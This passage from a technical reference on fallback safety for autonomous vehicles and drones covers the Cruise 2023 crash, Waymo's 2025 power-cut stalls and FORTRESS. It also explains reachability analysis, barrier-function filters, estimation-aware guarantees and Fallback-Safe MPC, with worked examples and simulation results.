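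Holding position only postpones the choice of a fallback. A drone whose camera has failed can hover in case the camera recovers, but only until it has just enough charge left to land. If the camera is still out at that point, the drone must land without it.

Handing over to a person has a similar problem. Sinha and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming that a handover is always safe. If an operator takes five seconds to connect, a car at 11 m/s travels 55 m in that time. The system therefore needs another fallback that keeps it safe until someone responds and works even if nobody does.

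### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (about 30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (about 12 km/h).

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes in the report that Cruise released. The car's software was supposed to choose between an emergency stop and a move to the outermost lane, depending partly on where the impact occurred. Just before the collision, the laser scanners used to locate the impact detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software was no longer tracking her consistently. It incorrectly located her at the side of the car and classified the crash as a side impact, which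 called for the milder response of pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane edge in the wrong place, so the software did not treat the car's position as an acceptable place to stop.

The fallback therefore depended on the same faulty picture of the scene that had made it necessary. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing before the pullover began. The car was already stationary and could have kept its brakes on without knowing where any pedestrian was. Instead, the fallback made it pull over, which required a clear path, and the car had lost the information needed to check for one.

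After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its failure to classify the woman consistently did not affect the response. It had no equally cautious default for her location. If it had treated every collision with a poorly tracked object as frontal, the car would have stayed still.

The car eventually stopped because of a measurement that did not depend on recognizing a person. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 s after the impact, and it came to rest 3 s later. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

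Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under it. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

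Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. The update fixes a known misclassification, but the choice of fallback still depends on the system classifying the collision correctly.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waiting for a person can also fail if many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

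Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo later suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

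A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, cars send 10 requests a minute and almost none has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next request will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, and Waymo did not publish its own staffing or waiting times, but any help desk staffed on the assumption that requests arrive independently has this weakness.

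Stopping and asking a remote operator for help is a reasonable fallback for a single car. But its safety depends on shared resources, such as operators and road space, which an analysis of one car at a time leaves out. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent. A fleet operator would need to check whether the fallback still works when something like a power cut or mobile network failure triggers it in hundreds of cars at once.

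Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It is also revising its confirmation rules, adopted out of caution when its service was smaller. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queues, but people will also check a mistaken car less often. Even a brief human check before the Cruise car moved might have prevented the dragging.

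### Letting a model choose the fallback from the scene

Engineers cannot list every safe landing place in a city in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that uses foundation models (large models trained on broad collections of text or images) to find fallback destinations from what a robot sees. FORTRESS does the slow reasoning during normal operation so it can respond quickly after an alarm.

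Engineers first describe a fallback in words, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model marks suitable points in the camera image, and FORTRESS converts them to three-dimensional coordinates and stores them. Another model lists general dangers, such as being near people or high temperatures. A text-embedding model then turns descriptions into vectors, placing similar meanings close together. For each danger φ, FORTRESS sets a distance threshold Δ_φ so that at least a set share of the descriptions of known safe scenes lie Δ_φ or farther from φ.

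After an alarm, object detectors describe what is near each point on a possible route. The system treats a point as unsafe if

Δ_φ − dist(description, φ) > 0

for any danger φ, or if the point is too close to a physical obstacle. A planner looks for a route to a stored destination that avoids all unsafe points, and tries another destination if it finds none. This lets the robot distinguish a ladder from a person standing on a ladder, even if its safe examples include no accidents.

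On the researchers' drone, finding landing points took about 6 s and listing dangers took 4 to 16 s, depending on the model. After the alarm, the danger check took about 0.01 s and route planning took 1.3 s. A drone flying at 10 m/s would travel 13 m before the route was ready, so it still needs an immediate response, such as braking to a hover.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. A comparison method that avoided only physical collisions planned routes close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another kept 4 m away from every detected object and often found no route. FORTRESS failed when every roof had something unsafe on it. Choosing a different roof after the alarm can't solve that, so the planner would have to avoid flying where no roof is safe to land on.

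The evidence on recognizing danger is more mixed. The researchers tested the method on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, using three embedding models and about ten listed dangers. The best embedding model caught 82% of unsafe descriptions and passed 98% of safe ones, but the other two caught only 59% and 51% of unsafe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly whether each scene was safe, caught every unsafe description but passed only 70% of safe ones and took 2.7 s on average. If both kinds of error count equally, FORTRESS with its best embedding model scores higher. For a fallback, however, missing a danger is usually worse than rejecting a good landing place, which favours o4-mini when the robot has time to wait.

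FORTRESS also depends on sensors that might fail. It needs cameras and depth measurements after the alarm, and the drone in the physical tests got its position from an external motion-capture system. FORTRESS can help when the sensors work but the original task has become unsafe, for example because the planned landing site is on fire. If the camera fails, the drone still has its stored landing points, but it can no longer check whether someone has walked onto the roof where it would land. Ganai and colleagues also note that their fixed safety distances do not yet account for wind or moving hazards.

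### Minimal risk conditions in vehicle rules

Vehicle engineers call the state in which a fallback ends a *minimal risk condition*. As Koopman explains, the industry standard, SAE J3016, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest achievable, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can qualify.

International rules have since moved to a more modest term. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A May 2026 drafting proposal, also listed there, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre"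 with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, summarizes the fallback duty in the UN's global technical regulation on automated driving systems. Systems that rely on a person in the vehicle to take over on request must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, so handing over control cannot be the only fallback. Other systems must work without such a person at all.

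The rules leave manufacturers to prove much of the safety of their systems. A UN meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs describes the rules as relying more on safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026), the January draft set a competent and careful human driver as the general standard. The Cruise pullover would fail that standard, since Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate.

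According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment. This duty matters for failures like Waymo's backlog because a track test of a single car cannot reproduce them.

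## Computing which states are still recoverable from an uncertain estimate

A fallback works only from some states, so after choosing one, the designer has to compute which states those are. When the state is known exactly, there are two established methods: the designer can solve an equation for the whole set in advance, or the system can simulate the fallback from its current state while running. Both methods need changes when the state is only an estimate.

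### The value function

The equation comes from the Hamilton–Jacobi approach that Mitchell and colleagues applied to aircraft. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. The *value function* V(x, t) is the closest the system comes to the failure set between time t and a final time T, if the controller and the disturbance both play as well as they can:

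V(x, t) = min over disturbances, max over controls, of the smallest l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T.

If V is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the failure set until T, whatever the disturbance does. If V is zero or negative, some disturbance can force a failure. The disturbance may depend on the controls applied so far but not on later ones.

For the car on the straight road, V has a simple formula. With a stationary obstacle p metres ahead and no disturbance, the closest approach is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

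V(p, v) = p − 0.2v − v²/10.

At 11 m/s and 15 m this gives 0.7 m, as before. If the road may slope by up to about 5% in either direction, the car's deceleration can change by up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, downhill, the car gains a little speed before its brakes act, then slows at only 4.5 m/s², and V falls to −0.9 m. With the slope uncertain, this state no longer counts as recoverable, though it would on a road known to be flat.

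Most systems have no such formula, and engineers have to solve for V numerically, working backwards from V(x, T) = l(x):

min { ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w),  l(x) − V } = 0.

The first term tracks how V changes along the path when both players choose their best moves. The second keeps V from exceeding the current distance, since the closest approach can't be farther than that. The solution also supplies a fallback control, the one that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. A filter can let the planner choose the controls until V is nearly zero, then apply the fallback. With a long enough horizon, the region where V is positive approaches the largest set in which the system can stay safe. The theorem on filtered learning takes that set as given.

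In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) notes that this computation is too slow to repeat each time a robot sees new surroundings, and trains neural networks in advance to approximate the answer. Because V never exceeds l, some of the networks learn only the difference between them, a correction for the robot's speed and limited controls that is subtracted from the measured distance. For the car, the correction is the stopping distance. These networks are built so that the correction is never negative, which means a network error cannot make the inside of a detected obstacle look safe. The correction can still be too small, and a robot moving too fast to stop would then look recoverable. One version handles systems with up to 13 state variables, far more than a grid can.

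### Simulating the fallback instead

Simulating one prepared fallback takes much less computation than solving the game, because the computer only has to follow a single path. The review by Kim and colleagues compares three filters that work this way.

A *backup control barrier function* measures the smallest safety margin h along the simulated fallback path, including how far inside the recovery set the path ends. The filter then requires

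h′ ≥ −α(h),

where h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little is left, so it never drops below zero. Among the control inputs that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's choice. The system never has to carry out the fallback itself.

*Model predictive shielding*, the simple design from the start of this reference, checks one step of the planner's action followed by the fallback. The third filter, *gatekeeper*, simulates many paths that differ in how long the planner stays in control before the fallback begins. It accepts the action if any path is safe, and records the safe path with the longest planner control. Because it also tries switching after a single step, it accepts everything that model predictive shielding accepts. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for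 backup barrier functions, except at the edge of the region where the barrier filter leaves the planner's action unchanged.

They tested the filters in three simulations. In the first, a robot had to pass a stationary obstacle, and gatekeeper left the planner in control in visibly more states than the other two filters. The other two simulations had moving obstacles. In one, a robot had to reach a goal in a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the corridor came through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. The other was set on a five-lane highway, where the fallback was to change to a designated empty lane while another vehicle was moving in the lane between.

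| Filter | Planner in control, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Planner in control, highway | Computing time, hallway / highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

These averages come from only five trials, but the reason for the difference is clear. The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket because they checked whether it could retreat now or one step from now. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left as soon as a later retreat was possible. Simulating candidate paths in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 ms.

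The extra freedom adds risk when the world model may be wrong. On the highway, gatekeeper let the car continue past the point where the other vehicle blocked the lane change, because the lane change would work again later. Until then, the car had no working fallback. If its sensors had failed during that time, it would have needed the planner to keep driving correctly until the lane was clear. Model predictive shielding is more restrictive, but after each accepted step, its fallback is available immediately. Designers who expect sudden faults may prefer it. Kim and colleagues also note that the quality of the fallback and the predictive model limits how well all three filters work.

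### What changes when the state is an estimate

Both methods become unsound if the system uses its estimate in place of the true state, because recoverability depends on the true state. Each new measurement also shifts the estimate. The error at a single moment does not show these shifts, and the equations of motion behind V do not include them. An estimate just inside the safe region can therefore be outside it after the next reading, even if the controller acted correctly.

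The simplest of several remedies is to assume a fixed limit on the error in the estimate. A *measurement-robust* barrier function requires the barrier condition to hold for every state within that limit of the estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, by Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), uses a similar assumption to check a finished controller and estimator together. The method treats the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error and searches for the worst combination of error and disturbance, which it can return as a counterexample when safety fails. The limit can always be set large enough to cover every perception error, but a large limit makes the result conservative.

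van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, point out that most barrier methods of this kind presuppose a barrier function for which a safe control input always exists. That is hard to find when brakes and motors have limited strength. They extend the simulated fallback instead. The filter simulates the fallback from the estimate and surrounds the path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The tube must stay out of the failure set and end inside the recovery set. If it does, the true state is recoverable too. When the filter can find no acceptable correction to the planner's action, the fallback itself is still a safe choice.

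The tube has to widen along the path because a small error in speed becomes a growing error in position. For a general system, the bound multiplies the starting error by e^(Lτ), where τ is the time since the fallback began. If the control enters the equations in the same way in every state, as it does for the car, L measures how strongly the system's motion depends on its state. For the car, L = 1. At 11 m/s it needs 2.4 s to stop, so the factor reaches about 11. If the combined starting error is at most 0.5 (in metres and metres per second), the tube then extends 5.5 m on either side of the path. A tighter formula for linear systems reduces the factor to 2.8 and the distance to 1.4 m. Both distances exceed the 0.7 m that the car has to spare, but the general formula would make it slow down much more. Van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the general bound can be impractical and suggest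 it for short fallbacks.

In one version of the method, the fallback follows its own prediction without new measurements until it reaches the recovery set. That would suit a system whose sensor has just failed, as long as it can measure well enough once it arrives. The guarantee then has no time limit and is not probabilistic. But it depends on a hard bound on the estimation error, and the analysis leaves out disturbances and errors in the equations of motion.

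A *belief barrier function* adjusts the margin to the estimator's current uncertainty. For a round obstacle, it subtracts κ standard deviations of the position error, measured in the direction of the obstacle, from the estimated distance to the edge. A larger κ makes the filter more cautious. The margin shrinks when the estimate is good, but the method uses only the current belief and does not predict how the uncertainty will change as the system moves.

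### Reachability over the estimate and its uncertainty

Paudel and Borquez include that development in the Hamilton–Jacobi game. They start from an estimator such as a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the equations of motion and then corrects the prediction with each measurement. The estimator keeps both the estimate x̂ and a *covariance matrix* Σ, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction.

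**The augmented state.** The game's state becomes z = (x, x̂, Σ), where x now contains only the quantities that the system knows exactly. For an uncertain position in two dimensions, Σ adds three numbers. In a Kalman filter, Σ evolves according to

Σ′ = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q − ΣCᵀR⁻¹CΣ.

A and C describe how the motion and the measurements depend on the state, while Q and R are the strengths of the motion noise and measurement noise. The actual readings do not appear directly in the equation, so the computation can predict that uncertainty will grow if, say, a vehicle drives away from the beacon it uses to locate itself.

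**Surprising measurements as an opponent.** The difference between a measurement and the one the estimator expected is called the *innovation*, e. It moves the estimate by Ke, where the gain K = ΣCᵀR⁻¹ is large when the estimate is uncertain and the sensor is accurate. Innovations are random and have no upper limit, so a worst-case game cannot include them as they are. Paudel and Borquez restrict each component to

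|eᵢ| ≤ κ√Sᵢᵢ, with S = CΣCᵀ + R,

and let the opponent choose the most harmful value at every instant. Real innovations rarely conspire in this way, so the computed unsafe region tends to be too large.

**The enlarged failure set.** If p̂ is the estimated position and Σ_pp the part of Σ that describes its error, the distance function becomes

ℓ(z) = l(x, p̂) − κ√λmax(Σ_pp).

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and equals the variance of the error in the direction where the error varies most. The failure set therefore grows by κ times the standard deviation in that direction. Solving the same equation as before with ℓ in place of l gives a value function V(z). If the state is known exactly and no noise disturbs the motion, V(z) reduces to the ordinary value function.

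**The probability.** Suppose V(z) is positive. Since V never exceeds ℓ, the estimated position must be more than κ√λmax from the original failure set, and only a larger position error could put the true position inside. If the error is Gaussian with covariance Σ_pp, its squared length, measured in standard deviations, follows a χ² distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the position has dimensions, n. The probability that the system is outside the failure set is therefore at least

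1 − P(χ²ₙ > κ²).

For a two-dimensional Gaussian estimate, the probability that the true state lies inside the κ-standard-deviation ellipse is 1 − e^(−κ²/2), which is 0.989 for κ = 3 and 0.865 for κ = 2. The usual figure of 99.7% for three standard deviations applies only in one dimension. In three dimensions, κ = 3 gives about 0.971.

The value function is used to keep the system's belief in the region where the bound applies, despite disturbances and surprising measurements. It does not appear in the probability.

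### Three simulated tests

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with several others in three simulations. In the first, a vehicle flies north while a pursuer with access to the true positions tries to hit it. In the second, a small drone flies past an obstacle in the worst possible wind. In the third, a car drives past an obstacle, measuring its position but never its heading. The position measurements come from a beacon and get noisier as the car drives away.

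The plain filter evaluates the ordinary value function at the estimated state. Two other filters add a fixed margin to that value, based either on the uncertainty at which the estimator settles or on the largest uncertainty considered. The table gives collision rates for κ = 3. The ranges for the pursuit cover three levels of initial uncertainty, with 7,500 runs at each level. The other tests used 2,000 runs per filter.

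| Filter | Pursuit | Drone | Car and beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Plain | 24.3–30.4% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Steady-state margin | 7.1–10.7% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Largest margin | 4.1–7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Belief barrier function | 3.8–7.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The plain filter was almost useless in the pursuit and failed in most runs of the other tests, because it acted too late. With the drone, it first intervened 0.78 m from the centre of a 0.5 m-radius obstacle, while the estimation-aware filter intervened at 1.41 m.

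For the drone and the car, a fixed margin worked nearly as well as the new method. The steady-state margin allowed four collisions in 2,000 drone runs and three in 2,000 car runs. The largest margin allowed none, though zero collisions in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. In these tests, the new method's advantage over the largest margin was less interference. It altered the car's steering in 29% of time steps instead of 49%, and its total correction was 36% smaller. The drone passed the obstacle with an average clearance of 0.49 m instead of 0.79 m. Over the whole drone flight, the new method also made the smallest total correction of any filter, because acting early allowed gentler manoeuvres.

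For the car, the steady-state margin required even less correction, about a fifth less in total than the estimation-aware filter. But Paudel and Borquez based the margin on the uncertainty near the obstacle, and a designer would have to know that uncertainty in advance. Around the car's course, the margin needed for κ = 3 ranges from about 0.3 m near the beacon to 1.2 m far from it.

The pursuit was the only test in which every fixed margin failed regularly. The noise was deliberately large, so corrections could move the estimate about as fast as the vehicles moved. These corrections used up the margin even when the vehicle steered perfectly. The new filter avoided most of the collisions but was very conservative. It intervened in 91 to 100% of runs, typically within the first 0.2 to 0.6 s. Around 70% of the runs would have ended without a collision even with no filter, so most of these interventions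 were unnecessary in hindsight. The region the filter treated as unsafe was on average 14 to 37 times as large as the ordinary unsafe region, depending on the uncertainty.

Oddly, all the filters had fewer collisions when the initial uncertainty was higher. This is probably because each run began 0.3 m outside the estimation-aware unsafe region, which is larger when uncertainty is higher, so the vehicle started with more room to avoid a collision.

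The augmented games have six or nine dimensions, too many for a grid. Paudel and Borquez therefore trained a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. Training took about 1.8 hours on one graphics processor for the pursuit. In a special case that a grid could handle, the network wrongly marked about 4% to 9% of the unsafe region as safe. The theorem assumes an exact solution, so the probability it allows for does not include this error.

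### What the 98.9% covers

The bound applies to each instant separately, not to a whole run. A 1.1% chance of being in the failure set at each instant can add up to a much larger chance of entering it at some point. If a run contained 50 instants with independent errors, each exactly at the bound, the chance of at least one failure would be 43%. The true figure is usually lower, because real errors persist from one instant to the next and a system spends much of its time far from any obstacle. In the pursuit with the least initial uncertainty, 2.5% of runs ended in a collision. That is more than the 1.1% allowed at each instant, but it does not contradict the theorem, although the network's errors may have contributed.

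The bound also relies on the estimator reporting its own error correctly. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, a margin of three reported standard deviations is only 1.5 true ones, and the guaranteed probability falls from 98.9% to 67.5%. Paudel and Borquez show that the bound still holds if the estimator overstates its error, meaning that Σ is replaced by a larger covariance. In the drone test, they used an estimator designed to provide such a covariance.

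A constant bias also violates the theorem's assumption that errors average to zero. The misted lens is an example, since the car's covariance does not account for the missing 5 m of sight. The noise in the simulations closely followed the estimator's model, so the tests show how well the filter handles uncertainty included in that model, but they do not test hidden faults.

### Guarantees for a whole run

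A guarantee for a whole run is possible if the designer bounds the largest error of the run instead of the error at each instant. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones without assuming that they are Gaussian. The designer first carries out M calibration runs in which the true state is known, and records the largest estimation error in each. The bound q is the kth smallest of these M numbers, with

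k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and α is the acceptable probability of exceeding the bound. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest. The largest error in the next run then stays below q with a probability of at least 95%. Since each run counts as one sample, it makes no difference how strongly the errors within it depend on one another.

Jahanshahi and Chen allow for some growth in the estimation error between measurements, enlarge the failure set to match, and work out how far measurements could shift the estimate. They then solve a Hamilton–Jacobi problem for the estimate alone, which has no more dimensions than the original problem. If the estimate starts in the resulting safe set and the filter keeps it there, the true state stays safe throughout the run with probability 1 − α.

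The method has the same drawback as a fixed margin because one bound has to cover the worst moment of a run. For the car with the beacon, it would apply the large error that occurs far from the beacon to the whole journey. Strict guarantees also require many calibration runs, at least 999 for a probability of 99.9%.

The most restrictive condition is that the calibration runs and the real run must be *exchangeable*, meaning that they come from the same process and their order carries no information. If every calibration run used a clean lens, the bound does not cover a run with a misted one. A filter that uses the bound also changes how the vehicle moves, which can change its estimation errors, so a designer should calibrate with the final filter in place. Even then, the 95% is an average over all runs, so runs in fog could fail much more often if fog is rare.

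Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, build a guarantee for the whole mission from shorter ones. Their robot represents its belief by thousands of sample states, called particles, each of which might be the truth. Between two measurements, the filter chooses controls that keep a set share of the particles out of the failure set, and it records the closest approach of each particle, so a brief violation counts too. Conformal prediction turns this into a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true state stays safe until the next measurement. Over M measurements the probability is at least

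(1 − δ)^M.

This product shrinks quickly. With δ = 0.01 and five measurements a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10 s is only about 60%. To raise it to 99%, δ would have to be about 0.0002, and the method would need nearly 5,000 particles. That is feasible, since a physical robot ran the filter 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. The harder problem is that a robot may be unable to move at all under such a strict limit. In one simulation, δ had to be set to 0.1 because the robot's initial belief was so wide. Over 50 measurements, the formal guarantee is then about 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs.

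The proof also assumes that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. This excludes the surprises that Paudel and Borquez model as an opponent. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw a measurement do this in their tests. In the test with the car and the beacon, however, measurement updates pushed the belief past the limit of the belief barrier function in 78% of runs. That test used a simpler filter in a different setting, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it gives reason to question the assumption.

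A robot can also be safe but too uncertain about its state to do its job. In one simulation by Vahs and colleagues, a robot could measure only its distance from an antenna, with an accuracy that depended on its position. With a simple controller and the safety filter, it stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached its goal in only 5%. With an added controller that steered it toward better measurements, it reached the goal in 95% of runs and was just as safe. *PRISM* (Rose and Jewison, 2026) makes reducing uncertainty part of route planning. It divides the problem into finding a path for the average state and shrinking the covariance along the way.

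## Planning the task and the fallback together

Even when a designer can compute which states are recoverable, the planner still has to do its task without leaving them. One way is to compute a nominal plan and a fallback at every step, and require both to begin with the same action. The system carries out that action, takes new measurements and computes both plans again. If a fault appears in the meantime, the system has already taken the first step of a working fallback and can continue with the second.

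The method extends *model predictive control* (MPC), which optimizes a short sequence of future actions, applies the first one and then repeats the calculation. Suppose the car near the crest is driving at 11.2 m/s with 15 m of visible road, and the nominal plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s². After one 0.2 s step, the car would have covered 2.3 m and would need another 13.0 m to brake, which together exceed the visible 15 m. If it held its speed instead, it would cover 2.2 m and need another 12.5 m, which fits, so the planner holds the speed.

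If the true speed may be up to 0.3 m/s higher than estimated and the visible road up to 0.5 m shorter, the fallback must work when both errors are at their largest. This lowers the highest estimated speed the car can hold from 11.3 to about 10.8 m/s.

### The Fallback-Safe MPC problem

Sinha and colleagues write this as an optimization problem for a robot whose vision can fail. While vision works, the estimation error x − x̂ stays inside a known bounded set E. After a fault, the error can take any value, and only the fallback measurement y = g(x) remains accurate.

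At each step the planner chooses nominal actions u₀, …, u_N, which may depend on the estimate, and fallback policies u₀ᶠ, …, u_Nᶠ, which may use only y. Let P_k contain every state the system could be in after following the fallback for k steps. The planner minimizes the cost of the nominal plan, subject to four conditions:

1. P_k contains no state in the failure set, for k = 0, …, N.
2. u_kᶠ(g(x)) lies in U for every x in P_k, for k = 0, …, N.
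3. P_{N+1} lies inside the recovery set X_R.
4. u₀(x̂) = u₀ᶠ(y).

The first condition keeps the entire path to safety free of collisions for all errors and disturbances within their bounds. The second rules out a fallback that needs more thrust or braking than the system has. The third requires the fallback to reach safety within N + 1 steps in every case. The fourth requires the task plan and the fallback to share their first action.

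Only the input limits restrict the later part of the nominal plan. It can even pass through the failure set, because the system replans before it gets there. The cost function does not include the fallback, so the fallback can be slow or uncomfortable as long as it works.

The planner computes the sets P_k one step at a time. Let Q_k contain the estimates that the system might hold after k steps, starting with Q₀ = {x̂}. Adding every error in E to every estimate in Q_k gives P_k. The next set, Q_{k+1}, then contains

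f(x, u_kᶠ(g(x)), w) − e′

for every x in P_k, every disturbance w in W and every new error e′ in E.

This counts the estimation error again at each step, so the sets grow quickly. In the drone simulations described below, vision locates the drone to within 5 cm in each direction, and wind can push it sideways by 5 cm per step. After 11 steps of a fallback without position measurements, the true position could be up to about 0.6 m to either side of the planned one, but the computed set extends at least 1.7 m to either side. The set is wider because the next plan will start from a new estimate with its own error, and the old fallback must still be acceptable from that estimate.

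For a linear system, the planner can compute the sizes of these sets in advance and shrink the permitted region to match. The planning problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. For nonlinear systems, Sinha and colleagues propose checking the fallback against a random sample of errors and disturbances. This is practical, but it verifies the fallback only for the sampled cases.

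The designer also has to choose E. A large set makes the robot cautious all the time, while a small one makes it abandon the task over minor errors.

### Why a fallback remains available

If the planner finds a solution once, it can find one at every later step until an alarm. The argument goes as follows.

1. The system applies the shared first action. Its new estimate is one of those in Q₁, since the old plan allowed for every possible error and disturbance.
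2. Take the old fallback, remove its first action and add one step of the recovery policy at the end.
3. From the new estimate, the states this shortened fallback could reach in k steps all lie among those the old fallback could reach in k + 1 steps. They therefore avoid the failure set and end in the recovery set.
4. The added step keeps the system in the recovery set, because that is how the designer chose the recovery policy.
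5. The nominal plan can begin with the same action as this fallback, so all four conditions hold again.

The optimizer may find a better solution, but it can always start from this one. If an alarm sounds instead, the system continues the fallback from the previous step. This requires no new estimate, and later vision errors don't affect the fallback because it doesn't use vision.

The proof requires the alarm to come no later than the first error outside E. If the alarm is late, the controller computes its next plans from a bad estimate, and the fallback it stores may not work. Sinha and colleagues calibrate their alarm statistically to make late alarms unlikely.

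Step 4 also requires the recovery set to hold for both estimated and true states, which can fail near the set's edge. For example, a drone may have landed safely 2 cm from a road while its estimate puts it on the road. The planner then finds no acceptable plan. Sinha and colleagues treat a missing plan as an alarm, so the system carries out the last fallback that passed the check. The same rule can cover an optimizer that runs out of time. It does not work at the first step, when no earlier fallback exists, so the system should not start the task until it has found one.

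After an alarm, the controller never returns to the task. The statistical guarantee covers only the first fault, and Sinha and colleagues leave resumption to future work. A delivery drone blinded by glare for a second would abandon the delivery.

### Two drone simulations

Both simulations use a drone that moves in a vertical plane and replans every 0.15 s. When vision fails, the position readings become random numbers between −10 and 10 m. The monitor detects this immediately and never raises a false alarm, so the simulations test only the planning.

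In the first, the drone breaks off its landing and climbs away. Its vision fails after 1.5 s, and its recovery set is any altitude of at least 2 m. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a plan for climbing back to that altitude ready at every step of the descent. The comparison controller allowed for the same 5 cm of normal vision error but assumed the error would never be larger, so it crashed after the vision failed.

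In the second scenario, the drone must cross a road 2 m wide to reach a point in the air beyond it. There is a landing area on each side of the road, and the drone must stay inside a box 20 m wide and 4 m high. At each step the planner solves the problem twice, once for each landing area. Of the solutions that work, it uses the one with the lowest objective value.

The drone first kept the near side reachable and slowed down as it approached the road. Once the planner found a safe path to the far side, the drone switched its fallback to that side and crossed. It could switch only because it could reach either side from some states. Over a much wider road there might be no such states, and the drone would have to wait at the edge or take another route.

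The comparison planner flew towards the goal and computed a fallback only after vision failed, using the last good position estimate. By then no safe landing area was within reach, and the aircraft came down on the road. The estimate was correct, so better information at that moment would not have helped, and landing safely would have required flying differently before the failure.

These are illustrative runs and say nothing about failure rates.

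### Contingency plans, branching plans and fail-safe trajectories

Fallback-Safe MPC belongs to a wider family of planners that prepare for a sudden change. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such a change as a switch between *modes*, such as normal and lost road grip, or another driver yielding and cutting in. A *scenario* s is one possible sequence of modes. The planner chooses an action u_{k,s} for each step k of each scenario, and minimizes the total cost over all scenarios. In every scenario the path must obey that scenario's dynamics, avoid its failure set and end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe. One more condition links the scenarios:

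u_{k,s} = u_{k,s′} for every k < τ(s, s′),

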